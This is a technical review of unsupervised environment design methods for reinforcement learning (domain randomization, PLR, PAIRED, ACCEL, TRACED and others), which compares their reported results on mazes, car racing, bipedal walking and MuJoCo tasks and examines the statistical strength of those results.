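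The example works because different levels reward different behaviour. If one policy were best on every level, adding random levels would not change which policy is optimal, and there would be no theoretical reason to discard anything. Mazes probably fall between these two cases, since the agent sees only a small patch and its network has limited capacity. Any benefit in mazes could also come from the learning process itself, for example if updates on nearly open mazes encourage habits that fail in structured ones.

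The guarantee also assumes that the curator finds the levels with the highest true regret. PLR can replay only levels the random generator has already drawn, and it ranks them by estimated regret. The original PLR score was a particularly poor estimate because it averaged the agent's absolute prediction errors, and so also favoured levels where the agent did worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with PVL or MaxMC.

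### Adding replay to PAIRED

REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) combines replay with PAIRED's learned generator. The protagonist and antagonist have separate level buffers. Their performance on each new maze determines the generator's reward and the maze's scores, but they learn only from replayed mazes. Since the generator is rewarded for high regret and the curator selects for it, the minimax regret guarantee also holds at equilibrium.

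Together with DR, PAIRED and robust PLR, this method forms a nearly complete two-by-two design in which the generator is either random or learned, and the agent trains either on everything the generator produces or only on a replayed selection.

### The maze experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested the replay methods in the same 25-block comparison in which DR beat PAIRED. Six of the eight tests are hand-designed: the spiral Labyrinth, the branching Maze, the connected SixteenRooms and a variant of each. The other two, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, are families of randomly generated mazes. In LargeCorridor, the goal is at the end of one of several corridors. The table shows mean solve rates after 250 million steps, with standard errors of at most 0.1.

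| Test maze | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | PAIRED | REPAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
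| Mean | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Selective replay raised the mean by about 0.2 with either generator, and the random generator was better than the learned one by about the same amount with or without replay. The learned generator therefore made results worse at this training budget, and the best method only selected from random mazes. Both forms of PLR also passed the published scores of the 2020 PAIRED agents well before 250 million steps, although those agents had trained for 3 billion.

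DR was close to robust PLR, or slightly ahead, in the room mazes and LargeCorridor. It beat plain PLR on SixteenRooms2, by 0.7 to 0.5. Maze and Maze2 account for half of robust PLR's lead over DR, and the two labyrinths and PerfectMaze account for most of the rest. Jiang and colleagues observed that the robust PLR agent had learned roughly to keep a wall on its right. That rule can solve any maze without loops, which may be why the agent did so much better than DR in the branching mazes.

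A random generator with 25 wall placements rarely produces long corridors, so it is not obvious where the agent could have learned to navigate them. PLR probably helps by selecting from many candidates. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, so a run draws roughly half a million new mazes for the 4,000 places in its replay buffer. PLR can then replay many times an unusual layout that a DR agent would see only once. The replayed mazes had longer shortest paths than the generator's average, and these paths grew during training, while the average path length under DR stayed the same.

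### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Plain PLR against DR is the cleanest comparison, since both methods use the same generator and update the agent equally often over the same number of steps. PLR leads by only 0.5 to 0.4, with a standard error of up to 0.1 on its mean. Robust PLR leads DR by more, 0.6 to 0.4, with half as many updates. It also beats plain PLR in the table, but at equal steps their errors overlap. Jiang and colleagues report a significant advantage for robust PLR over both PLR and DR at equal numbers of updates, which took 500 million steps for robust PLR and 250 million for the others. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced a later benchmark, describes robust PLR's advantage over plain PLR as seen "in some domains".

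PLR also had four settings to tune that DR lacks: the replay rate, buffer size, temperature and score. The search chose them by results on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze. This extra tuning doesn't seem to explain the lead, because on the five other tests robust PLR averages 0.62 and DR 0.38. Three of those five are variants of the tuning mazes, but on the other two, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, robust PLR still averages 0.7 and DR 0.5.

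PLR also differs from DR in two ways at once. It selects mazes by score, and it shows the agent the same mazes repeatedly, whereas DR almost never repeats one. The experiment can't separate these effects because it has no version that replays stored mazes regardless of score. Results on Procgen offer some indirect evidence that repetition alone isn't enough. Replaying levels purely by time since the last visit did considerably worse than uniform sampling, as did replaying purely by score, and replay helped only when the two were combined.

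The gap nearly vanished in the runs with 50 wall placements and 500 million steps, where DR and the replay methods all scored close to the maximum on most test mazes. The methods also performed similarly on Maze and PerfectMaze, which remained difficult enough for a difference to show. This suggests that the filter adds little once ordinary random mazes contain enough structure. The longer training may also have narrowed the gap, since the main comparison did not include a 500-million-step run of DR with 25 placements. In a 2026 rerun on a similar set of eight mazes, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports a mean of 0.83 for PLR and 0.76 for DR, a much smaller lead than robust PLR had in 2021.

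## Car racing from 2021

In mazes, the gain from replaying selected levels shrank when the random generator already produced enough structure. Jiang and colleagues also ran the same methods on a simulated car-racing task that rewards the car for each stretch of road it covers. DR beat both methods that used a learned generator, but robust PLR scored over 50% higher than DR.

### Tracks and rewards

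The task extends CarRacing, a driving environment from OpenAI's Gym library. Each level is a closed loop of road, shaped as a smooth Bézier curve with 12 control points inside a circle. DR draws the points at random. PAIRED's generator picks them one at a time from a 10 by 10 grid and can't use the same cell twice.

The agent sees a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, which shows the car and the nearby road from above. It sets the steering, accelerator and brake on continuous scales, and each choice lasts for eight simulator steps. The road is divided into equal-value tiles. Each newly visited tile earns 1000 divided by the number of tiles, and each simulator step costs 0.1. A car that has covered a share c of the tiles after n steps therefore has a return of

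$$1000\,c - 0.1\,n.$$

An episode on a training track lasts at most 1,000 steps. Completing the lap on the last step earns 900 points, and finishing 500 steps sooner adds only 50. The return therefore mostly measures how much of the track the car covers before time runs out or it strays too far from the road, which ends the episode early.

The test set contains replicas of 20 Formula One (F1) circuits, each with a limit of 1,500 to 2,500 steps. No setting of 12 control points can reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues left out the Japanese and Canadian circuits because sections of their road overlap.

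Random tracks have few sharp turns, probably because a hairpin needs several neighbouring control points to fall in a particular arrangement. The benchmark also limits how tightly the road can curve. Some random tracks do contain hairpins, or stretches of road that run side by side in the car's view. Jiang and colleagues give this as one reason why DR transfers fairly well to the F1 circuits. It also means that a filter can select such tracks from the random ones.

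### The 2021 results

Each method had 10 training runs of 5 million agent steps (40 million simulator steps), followed by 10 attempts per run on every circuit. The table shows mean returns with standard errors for five of the circuits and for the full set.

| Circuit | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | PAIRED | REPAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 328 ± 16 | 327 ± 15 | 474 ± 12 | 72 ± 20 | 293 ± 19 |
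| China | 115 ± 24 | 84 ± 20 | 228 ± 24 | −101 ± 9 | 7 ± 18 |
| Netherlands | 328 ± 26 | 418 ± 21 | 419 ± 25 | 70 ± 20 | 307 ± 21 |
| Russia | 382 ± 30 | 479 ± 24 | 649 ± 14 | 51 ± 21 | 419 ± 25 |
| USA | 263 ± 31 | 243 ± 28 | 381 ± 33 | −119 ± 11 | 120 ± 25 |
| Mean of all 20 | 341 ± 22 | 408 ± 12 | 534 ± 7 | 19 ± 15 | 293 ± 18 |

Robust PLR beat DR on all 20 circuits, by margins ranging from 91 points (Netherlands) to 292 (Bahrain). Plain PLR's lead over DR was smaller, and DR was slightly ahead in Belgium, China and the USA, though those differences were well within the errors. DR beat PAIRED on every circuit. It also beat REPAIRED, which replays tracks from PAIRED's generator, on every circuit except Russia.

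DR's mean score of 341 implies its agents covered 34% to 54% of the average circuit, depending on how many episodes ended early. For robust PLR the range is 53% to 73%. Jiang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent, which had the best results on the original CarRacing task after 8.2 billion training steps. It averaged 477, and DR beat it on six circuits, though this comparison uses only one trained copy of AttentionAgent.

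Tuning doesn't explain robust PLR's lead. The general learning settings came from a search that trained agents with DR, which should favour DR if anything. The search for PLR's own settings used results on three of the test circuits (Italy, Singapore and Germany), but the gaps between the methods on the other 17 are almost the same as on the full set. On those 17, DR averages 340, PLR 395 and robust PLR 525.

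PLR's settings made it much less selective here than in the mazes. A full-length episode takes 125 agent steps, so a run fits about 40,000 episodes, about half of them on new tracks. That gives about 20,000 candidates for 8,000 places in the buffer, compared with roughly half a million mazes for 4,000 places. Time since the last visit also determined 70% of the replay probability, compared with 30% in the mazes. There are only two or three replays per buffer place on average, so heavy repetition of a few tracks is unlikely to have produced the gain.

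Leaving the random tracks out of training raised scores more than adding replay to DR did. Plain PLR scored 67 points higher than DR, and robust PLR scored another 126 points higher with half as many updates as plain PLR. In mazes, the two forms of PLR scored within each other's error margins at equal steps. The gap in car racing may be because the F1 circuits are harder than most random tracks, so updates on ordinary tracks pull the agent towards driving that works less well on the F1 circuits.

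### Why PAIRED failed on race tracks

By the end of training, PAIRED's protagonist couldn't drive even the original CarRacing tracks, which are simpler than the new ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the generator over-exploiting the performance gap between the two agents. It finds simple tracks that suit the antagonist, and the protagonist learns habits that work poorly everywhere.

A simple track can give the generator more reward than a difficult one. In a made-up example, the antagonist scores 850 on an oval and the protagonist 400, while on a track full of hairpins both leave the road early and score 200 and 150. The generator's reward is the difference, which is 450 for the oval and 50 for the hairpins. In a maze, the gap mostly closes once the protagonist can reach the goal, but on a race track any difference in distance covered still adds to the generator's reward. In the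 experiment, PAIRED's tracks gradually became less complex.

This doesn't explain why the protagonist never caught up on the simple tracks. It may have failed partly because it saw too narrow a range of them, since replaying older tracks in REPAIRED raised the mean from 19 to 293. The tuning may also have contributed. As in the mazes, the search included no entropy bonus above 0.01 for the generator, and 0 was chosen for PAIRED.

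### Selecting tracks for diversity

A buffer chosen by regret can fill up with tracks that demand nearly the same driving. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) added a diversity score to robust PLR to prevent this. Its method, DIPLR, collects the agent's states and actions on each track and computes the Wasserstein distance between two such collections, which is the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. A track's diversity is its distance from the nearest other track in the buffer. The replay probability combines the track's ranks by diversity and by PVL.

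The test covered the original CarRacing track and three F1 circuits, with 10 runs per method. DR and robust PLR both came close to the best possible result on the original track and the Italian circuit. DIPLR had a higher aggregate score than both, but this score counts a return of 200 as zero and 800 as the maximum, which magnifies differences in that range. The paper shows DR's results only as plots, apparently from new runs, so there is no exact DR score.

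DIPLR may also have used far more simulation than DR. In its pseudocode, the agent replays every stored track at each iteration to update the distances, and the stated budget of about 5.5 million steps is too small to include many of those episodes.

*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) combined diversity with a learned generator, a combination that only matched DR in mazes. The generator's reward is the difference in return between the current agent and a slightly older copy of it, so there is no separate antagonist to train. The buffer favours tracks on which the agent's observations differ from those on other tracks. Over five runs, this method had a higher mean return than DR and the other baselines on the original track, Italy and Germany. DR's results again appear only as plots, but this time they clearly come from new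 runs, since the 2021 experiment used 10 runs per method.

### Novelty scores and a new run of DR

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, reran DR on all 20 circuits and printed the results. Their method, CENIE, measures how unfamiliar a track is compared with the agent's recent training, whereas DIPLR compares it only with the tracks now in the buffer. CENIE fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to recent state–action pairs, using features that the agent's network extracts from the images. If X is the set of pairs from one episode and p the fitted density, the track's novelty is

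$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\log p(x).$$

The novelty score is high when the agent meets situations that were rare in its recent experience. Half of the replay probability comes from novelty and half from positive value loss (PVL). The table compares mean returns over the 20 circuits with the 2021 figures.

| Method | 2021, 10 runs | 2025, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 341 ± 22 | 214 ± 115 |
| Minimax adversary | not reported | 99 ± 92 |
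| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | 105 ± 132 |
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 | 392 ± 28 |
| DIPLR | not run | 499 ± 20 |
| Robust PLR, novelty only | not run | 465 ± 42 |
| Robust PLR, novelty and PVL | not run | 553 ± 32 |

The new method scored 553 and DR 214, but the gap is less certain than these scores suggest. If the ± figures are standard errors, as the paper's caption suggests, DR's individual runs varied nearly four times as much as in 2021, and one or two may have failed almost completely. DR's drop from 341 to 214 could then be chance. Robust PLR's 178-point lead over DR is also only about one and a half times its error. On the USA circuit, DR was nominally ahead of robust PLR, by 173 to 155.

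Robust PLR's score fell from 534 in 2021 to 392 in the rerun. The drop is about five times the combined error, so something in the setup must have changed, even though Teoh and colleagues used the code that Jiang's team had released. The step limits they list differ from the 2021 ones for China, Mexico and Russia, but that can't explain the lower scores on most of the other circuits. The best new score, 553, is indistinguishable from the 534 that robust PLR reached in 2021 without a novelty score. Adding novelty therefore shows a benefit only when compared with the weaker rerun.

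In the rerun, novelty alone did at least as well as PVL alone (465 against 392, with large errors). Teoh and colleagues also found that adding novelty left the total PVL in the buffer about the same or slightly higher. They suggest that the agent predicts value least accurately in situations it has seldom met, which raises PVL there. PVL may therefore partly measure unfamiliarity, and on race tracks both scores could be high for the same rare sharp turns.

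Neither study tested ACCEL, the method that edits stored levels, on race tracks. Teoh and colleagues give the complexity of editing a track as their reason.

### Racing against an opponent

*MAESTRO* (2023) extended the F1 benchmark to races between two cars. Regret in these races depends on the opponent as well as the track, so the method keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a buffer of tracks on which the learning agent has high regret against that opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, plots regret for 16 random tracks against every opponent in the population, to show that choosing the track and the opponent separately can miss the pair with the highest regret. The tracks MAESTRO selected gained sharp turns as training went on.

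The evaluation compared MAESTRO with six baselines over five runs, using returns, win rates and time spent on the grass in races between the trained agents. These returns depend on the other agents in the pool, so they can't be compared with the 341 or 214 that DR agents scored when driving alone.

### Does frequent reward favour random sampling?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that DR is stronger in car racing than in mazes because frequent reward simplifies the learning problem. DR should also waste fewer episodes than in mazes, because nearly every random track is drivable and even a poor driver earns some reward on the first few tiles.

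The scores support this only in part. DR had a positive mean return on every circuit in 2021, whereas it scored zero on two of the eight tests in the 25-block mazes. But relative to robust PLR, DR was hardly stronger in racing, reaching 64% of robust PLR's mean on the race tracks and about 67% in the mazes. The first figure rises to 74% if returns are measured from that of a car that never moves, which is about −195 on the average circuit. The advantage of selecting levels was also clearer in racing, where it was about eight times its standard error.

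Frequent reward probably helps both DR and the filter. PVL can't rank mazes that the agent has never solved, but on a race track the value function's predictions can be wrong at every tile the agent reaches or misses, so PVL can distinguish between tracks from early in training.

Drivable tracks aren't necessarily useful for training. The minimax adversary can't block off a goal here, but in the rerun by Teoh and colleagues its agents still scored an average of only 99, compared with 214 for DR, though both figures are very uncertain. A direct test of the reward's effect would keep the tracks the same and reward only a completed lap, but none of these experiments did this.

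The scoring also makes DR look stronger than it would in a maze, because a car gets substantial credit for covering half a circuit, while an agent gets none for getting halfway through a maze. DR's agents covered at most 54% of the average circuit in 2021, so they can have completed the lap in no more than about half of their attempts, and may have done so in far fewer.

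## Bipedal walking from 2022

In car racing, even a poor driver earned some reward on almost any random track. Bipedal walking also rewards every bit of progress, but its random generator mostly produces terrain that a beginner can't cross. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared UED with DR on this task and introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds hard levels by repeatedly making small changes to easier ones.

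### The walker and its terrain

A simulated two-legged robot has to cross a strip of terrain seen from the side. At each step it receives 24 numbers, which include the angle and speed of its body and joints, whether each foot touches the ground, and the distances to the ground ahead. It responds with four torques, one for each hip and knee. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for using its motors, and a full crossing earns about 300 points. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the episode.

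Eight parameters describe the terrain. Six are the minimum and maximum sizes of the stumps, stairs and pits, and the other two are the number of stair steps and the roughness of the ground.

| Obstacle | Largest value | Range for easy starting levels | Size of one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (two limits) | 5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stair height (two limits) | 5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stair steps | 9 | 1 | 1 |
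| Pit width (two limits) | 10 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Roughness | 10 | 0 to 0.6 | up to 0.6 |

DR draws each parameter uniformly between its smallest and largest values. A random seed then fixes the individual obstacles, so a level consists of the eight parameters and the seed.

Of the six test terrains, Basic has only gentle slopes, Hardcore mixes all the obstacles, and the other four each isolate one difficulty: stairs of height 2 with five steps, pits of width 5, stumps of height 2, and ground with a roughness of 5.

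None of these values is above the middle of its range, but random training terrain is usually much harder because it combines every obstacle. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes Hardcore as having stumps up to 3 high, pits up to 5 wide, stairs of height 1 with at most five steps, and the same roughness as Basic, about 1. If the eight draws are independent, only about one random terrain in 5,000 is as easy as Hardcore or easier on every parameter.

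An agent that keeps falling can learn to stand still, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that this happened with the methods that trained on the full random range. A return near zero can therefore come from an agent that hardly walks.

### How ACCEL works

ACCEL keeps the level buffer of robust PLR, scores levels by positive value loss (PVL), and adds an editing step. Cho and colleagues list the settings below for the released walking code.

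1. The generator fills part of the buffer with initial levels. In the main version these come from the easy ranges in the table, so the ground is nearly flat. A second version draws them from the same full range as DR.
2. Training then proceeds as in robust PLR, with new levels 10% of the time, replayed ones 90% of the time, and a buffer that holds 1,000.
3. ACCEL copies levels that the agent has just replayed and makes three edits to each copy. An edit picks one of the eight parameters at random and adds or subtracts the amount in the table.
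4. The agent plays the edited copies without learning, and those with high enough scores enter the buffer, where ACCEL can later edit them again.

An edit is as likely to lower a stump as to raise it. Terrain gets harder only because the buffer keeps the edited copies with high scores, which tend to be slightly beyond what the agent has mastered.

This can reach terrain that independent draws almost never produce. Suppose the agent can currently learn only from terrain where each of the eight parameters lies within a particular tenth of its range. A random draw has a one in 100 million chance of meeting all eight conditions. An edited copy of a level that already meets them differs in at most three parameters, each by a small step, so it has a good chance of still meeting them or narrowly missing. As the agent improves, the useful region moves, and the stored levels can follow it. Going from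 flat ground to stumps of height 2 takes at least ten upward edits to each of the two limits, and the agent learns between edits.

The argument depends on regret changing gradually with the parameters, which Parker-Holder and colleagues state as an assumption. This assumption seems plausible for terrain, where a stump 0.2 higher is usually only a little harder to climb, but less so for a maze, where one extra wall can seal off the goal.

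The main version also has an advantage besides editing. The full-range generator would produce a level within all the easy ranges about twice in a billion draws, so in practice robust PLR never trains on nearly flat ground.

### The 2022 results

The comparison in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* used 10 training runs per method and 30,000 agent updates, followed by 100 episodes per run on each test terrain. The table shows mean returns with standard errors across runs, and "PLR" there means robust PLR.

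| Terrain | DR | PAIRED | PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 262 ± 19 | 207 ± 30 | 304 ± 2 | 317 ± 2 | 318 ± 1 |
| Hardcore | 24 ± 8 | −47 ± 11 | 83 ± 9 | 163 ± 31 | 236 ± 9 |
| Stairs | 23 ± 4 | −27 ± 12 | 48 ± 4 | 59 ± 11 | 92 ± 9 |
| Pits | 11 ± 8 | −68 ± 10 | 46 ± 11 | 50 ± 13 | 133 ± 39 |
| Stumps | −5 ± 6 | −76 ± 10 | 8 ± 6 | 45 ± 50 | 189 ± 11 |
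| Roughness | 52 ± 9 | −5 ± 26 | 127 ± 7 | 212 ± 22 | 249 ± 12 |
| Mean | 61 | −3 | 103 | 141 | 203 |

Agents trained with DR learned to walk on gentle ground but made little progress on other terrain. As in mazes and car racing, DR beat PAIRED but did worse than robust PLR. It also scored below ALP-GMM, which averaged 79 and bases its curriculum on the agent's learning progress instead of its regret.

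All methods had the same number of updates, but PLR used 1.96 billion simulation steps and ACCEL 2.07 billion, while DR needed only about 1 billion because it learns from every episode. The general learning settings probably didn't hurt DR, since Parker-Holder and colleagues tuned them by training agents with DR and testing on Hardcore.

PLR spent roughly half of its steps scoring new terrain. Since each episode lasted at most 2,000 steps, it scored at least 490,000 random terrains. By the estimate above, only about 1 in 4,900 would be as mild as Hardcore, so PLR had little easy terrain to select from.

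### How much the easy start contributes

ACCEL's main version, which starts from easy terrain, leads DR by 142 points on average. The version that starts from random terrain leads DR by 80, so the easy start accounts for the other 62 points, or 44% of the lead. It also accounts for 62 points of the main version's 100-point lead over PLR.

The contributions of editing and the easy start differ between terrains. On rough ground, ACCEL with a random start scored 85 points more than PLR, and the easy start added only 37. On pits, ACCEL with a random start scored 50 against PLR's 46, so nearly all of ACCEL's advantage came from the easy start. On stumps, the random-start version averaged 45 with a standard error of 50 over 10 runs. Individual agents therefore differed widely, and some must have learned to cross stumps while others kept falling.

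The experiment lacks a DR baseline that also has access to easy terrain. With DR restricted to the easy ranges, the agent would never encounter a stump above 0.4, but a random mixture of easy and hard terrain would be a fair baseline. The missing comparison is important because such a mixture beat replay of selected full-range terrain on the Go1 in the robot experiments of Gilewicz and colleagues.

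In the appendix, Parker-Holder and colleagues report training the same kind of agent directly on Hardcore for a billion steps. It reached a return of 239 there, against 236 for ACCEL. They included this run to check what their learning algorithm could achieve, but Hardcore draws its obstacles at random, so the run also tests DR with a narrower generator. Changing the generator raised DR's return on Hardcore from 24 to 239 without any selection of levels.

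ACCEL still had the harder task because it was trained without information about which terrain the test would use. The appendix gives no score for the Hardcore-trained agent on the other five terrains, where it may well have performed worse.

### The comparison with POET

The walking task with adjustable terrain comes from POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. POET evolves a population of terrains and trains a separate agent for each one, occasionally moving agents between terrains. It keeps only terrains on which returns fall between 50 and 300, a range chosen by hand. ACCEL trains a single agent and uses estimated regret instead of this range.

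Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ACCEL, PLR and ALP-GMM for 50,000 updates on POET's original five parameters, which exclude stairs. They did not rerun POET but applied its published thresholds for high stumps, wide pits and rough ground. Terrain above all three thresholds counts as "extremely challenging", and its share of ACCEL's buffer grew throughout training.

Although ACCEL's buffer contained hard terrain, its agents succeeded only 12% of the time on new terrain from the extremely challenging category, compared with 1% for PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM. On six parameter settings that POET had solved, ACCEL's mean success rates ranged from 0% to 12%. The task was harder for ACCEL because its agents faced a new random terrain in every episode, while each of POET's agents had mastered one terrain with a fixed seed.

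ACCEL needed under 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, according to the paper's results section (the introduction gives 0.05%). This supports the claim that editing finds hard terrain with little simulation. The comparison provides no evidence about DR, which was not among the methods trained on the five parameters.

### TRACED

TRACED follows ACCEL's procedure but changes the score that decides which levels to replay. Its designers, Cho and colleagues, argue that PVL captures only errors in the agent's value predictions and misses errors about how the environment behaves. They therefore train a recurrent network to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. If ℓ_t is its squared error at step t of an episode of length T, a level's difficulty is

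$$D = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t.$$

They prove that the added term bounds the part of the regret estimate that comes from an inaccurate model of the environment. But the walker does not plan with this network, so the network's accuracy does not affect the walker's actual regret on a terrain. The term may work mainly as a measure of unfamiliarity, much like the novelty score that Teoh and colleagues used on race tracks.

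The second addition, co-learnability, is meant to favour levels that help the agent on other levels. For a level i that the agent plays at selection step k, it is the average drop in difficulty over the set S of levels replayed at the next step:

$$C_i(k) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\left[D_j(k) - D_j(k+1)\right].$$

TRACED ranks levels by D + βC and replays the highest-ranked ones most often. The formula takes little compute, and Cho and colleagues present it as a practical substitute for measuring each level's own contribution. But none of its terms is specific to a single level, so all levels that the agent plays at the same step get the same credit, whether or not they helped.

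Each method had five training runs, which collected experience from four parallel copies of the walker instead of ACCEL's original 16. Each update therefore used a quarter as much data as in 2022. The table shows mean returns after 10,000 updates.

| Terrain | DR | PLR | ACCEL | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 113 ± 63 | 132 ± 57 | 282 ± 5 | 294 ± 4 |
| Hardcore | −20 ± 7 | −17 ± 6 | 38 ± 15 | 87 ± 18 |
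| Stairs | −18 ± 7 | −7 ± 7 | −39 ± 11 | −29 ± 10 |
| Pits | −34 ± 16 | −46 ± 16 | −65 ± 8 | −39 ± 11 |
| Stumps | −25 ± 7 | −28 ± 6 | −79 ± 5 | 34 ± 55 |
| Roughness | −1 ± 12 | 4 ± 10 | 162 ± 28 | 193 ± 22 |
| Mean | 3 ± 15 | 6 ± 11 | 50 ± 11 | 90 ± 13 |

If a return above 230 counts as a success, DR never succeeded on stairs, pits or stumps, and ACCEL succeeded only on stairs, in 3% of episodes. DR still scored higher than ACCEL on all three terrains, probably because its agents moved less, fell less often and so lost fewer points. Over all six terrains, the success rates were 6% for DR, 7% for PLR, 29% for ACCEL and 36% for TRACED.

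More training did not help DR. After 20,000 updates, it had used slightly more computing time than ACCEL at 10,000 updates and about as much simulation (roughly 164 million steps against 174 million), but its mean return was −2. So, at least in this setup, ACCEL's lead doesn't come from the extra simulation it uses to score levels.

The easy start could still explain why ACCEL and TRACED did well in this experiment. When training began, their buffers held only levels below a set of difficulty thresholds that about 4% of full-range random terrain would satisfy. DR, PLR and ADD had no such start. ADD, which generates levels with a diffusion model guided by estimated regret, averaged 14 ± 14, and both it and PLR were indistinguishable from DR.

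The comparison between TRACED and ACCEL avoids this problem because both start the same way. TRACED's buffer became harder much sooner. After 10,000 updates, 15% of its terrain exceeded at least two of the thresholds, while none of ACCEL's did. To see which addition mattered, Cho and colleagues removed each in turn:

| Version | Mean return after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|
| ACCEL | 50 ± 11 |
| With co-learnability only | 62 ± 11 |
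| With transition-prediction error only | 78 ± 18 |
| TRACED (both) | 90 ± 13 |

The order suggests that the prediction error contributes more. But no single addition changes the mean by much more than the combined error of the two versions being compared. The separate contributions are therefore uncertain, and co-learnability's contribution is especially weak.

Cho and colleagues also tried four nearby settings of the weights α and β, with one run each, and got means of 47, 80, 64 and 42, two of which are below ACCEL's 50. Single runs vary too much to prove that TRACED needs precise tuning, but these results don't support the paper's claim of consistently strong results across settings either.

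### A wider test in continuous control

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Environments*, tested regret-based methods on six standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where agents control a cheetah, an ant, a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Each level changes the physics but not the ground. Training varied motor strength and gravity by up to 30% in either direction, with the fluid's viscosity replacing gravity for the swimmer.

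Each method had five training runs of 5.76 million steps per task. The tests weakened the motors and, in the two harder settings, also increased gravity or viscosity. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six tasks. A score of 1 equals the best average result on the unmodified task.

| Method | Motors −22% | Motors −45%, gravity +11% | Motors −45%, gravity +33% |
|---|---|---|---|
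| DR | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| PAIRED | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| REPAIRED | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| CLUTR | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

CLUTR is a variant of PAIRED whose generator chooses levels using a compressed description of them that was learned in advance. Both methods were worse than DR in all three settings. ACCEL and robust PLR were better than DR in the two harder settings, though Chang and colleagues conclude that the gains over simple baselines were smaller than they had expected.

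The first test's 22% reduction is within the 30% limit, although Chang and colleagues describe it as slightly beyond the training range. DR did almost as well as the best method on that test. The gap was larger on tests outside the training range, reaching 0.09 when both changes were outside it. This fits the theoretical expectation that selection helps mainly at the extremes.

Random sampling is also at less of a disadvantage here than on the walking terrain. There, impassable ground and a shortage of easy levels each hinder learning independently. Neither problem arises when the physics changes by at most 30%, and every method learned to perform well on the unmodified tasks.

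It isn't clear what the successful methods selected. Chang and colleagues plotted gravity, viscosity and selected motor strengths over training and found no clear trend for any method, including ACCEL. An average could hide a shift towards both ends of the range, which would explain the better scores outside that range, but the study doesn't report how spread out the selected values were.

### The gains compared with the spread across runs

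The 2022 paper gives an error of about 13 for DR's mean over the six terrains, but that figure seems to come mostly from differences between terrains, so it is a poor measure of how much training runs vary. The error of a method's mean can't be larger than the average of its six terrain errors, and the table below uses that average as an upper limit for 2022. For the 2025 runs, it uses the errors Cho and colleagues reported.

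| Comparison | Runs per method | Gain in mean return | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR over DR, 2022 | 10 | 41 | at most 11 | at least 3.7 |
| ACCEL with random start over PLR, 2022 | 10 | 38 | at most 22 | at least 1.7 |
| ACCEL with easy start over random start, 2022 | 10 | 62 | at most 25 | at least 2.5 |
| ACCEL with easy start over DR, 2022 | 10 | 142 | at most 16 | at least 8.7 |
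| PLR over DR, 2025 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 0.2 |
| ACCEL over DR, 2025 | 5 | 47 | 19 | 2.5 |
| TRACED over ACCEL, 2025 | 5 | 40 | 17 | 2.3 |
| TRACED over DR, 2025 | 5 | 87 | 20 | 4.3 |

ACCEL's full lead over DR in 2022 is far too large to be chance. The gain from editing alone is less certain, mostly because the random-start agents' results on stumps varied so much. PLR clearly outperformed DR in 2022 but showed no gain in 2025, when the agents had learned from only about a twelfth as many steps. Selecting from mostly impassable terrain may help only after a long training run.

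TRACED's lead over ACCEL is the most fragile of the larger gains. Almost half of it comes from stumps, where TRACED's error is 55 points. The paper's text gives the error of TRACED's overall mean as 32, but its table gives 13. With the larger figure, the lead would be only about 1.2 times its error.

The MuJoCo study gives no error estimates for its test scores, so a similar calculation isn't possible. Counting wins across the six tasks is a rough substitute, since the tasks used separate training runs. In the hardest setting, ACCEL beat DR on all six, which would happen about once in 64 times if the two were equally good. With motors 22% weaker, it won on five of the six, by at most 0.03.

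## Maze comparisons run again from 2023

The 2022 paper that introduced ACCEL also tested it in mazes. ACCEL started from empty rooms and made edits that added or removed walls or moved the goal. Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that ACCEL's agents did better than those trained with DR, PAIRED and robust PLR, both on hand-designed mazes and on random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, over eleven times the area of the training mazes. Together with the 2021 results, this suggested a clear ranking for mazes, with ACCEL first, robust PLR second and DR well behind.

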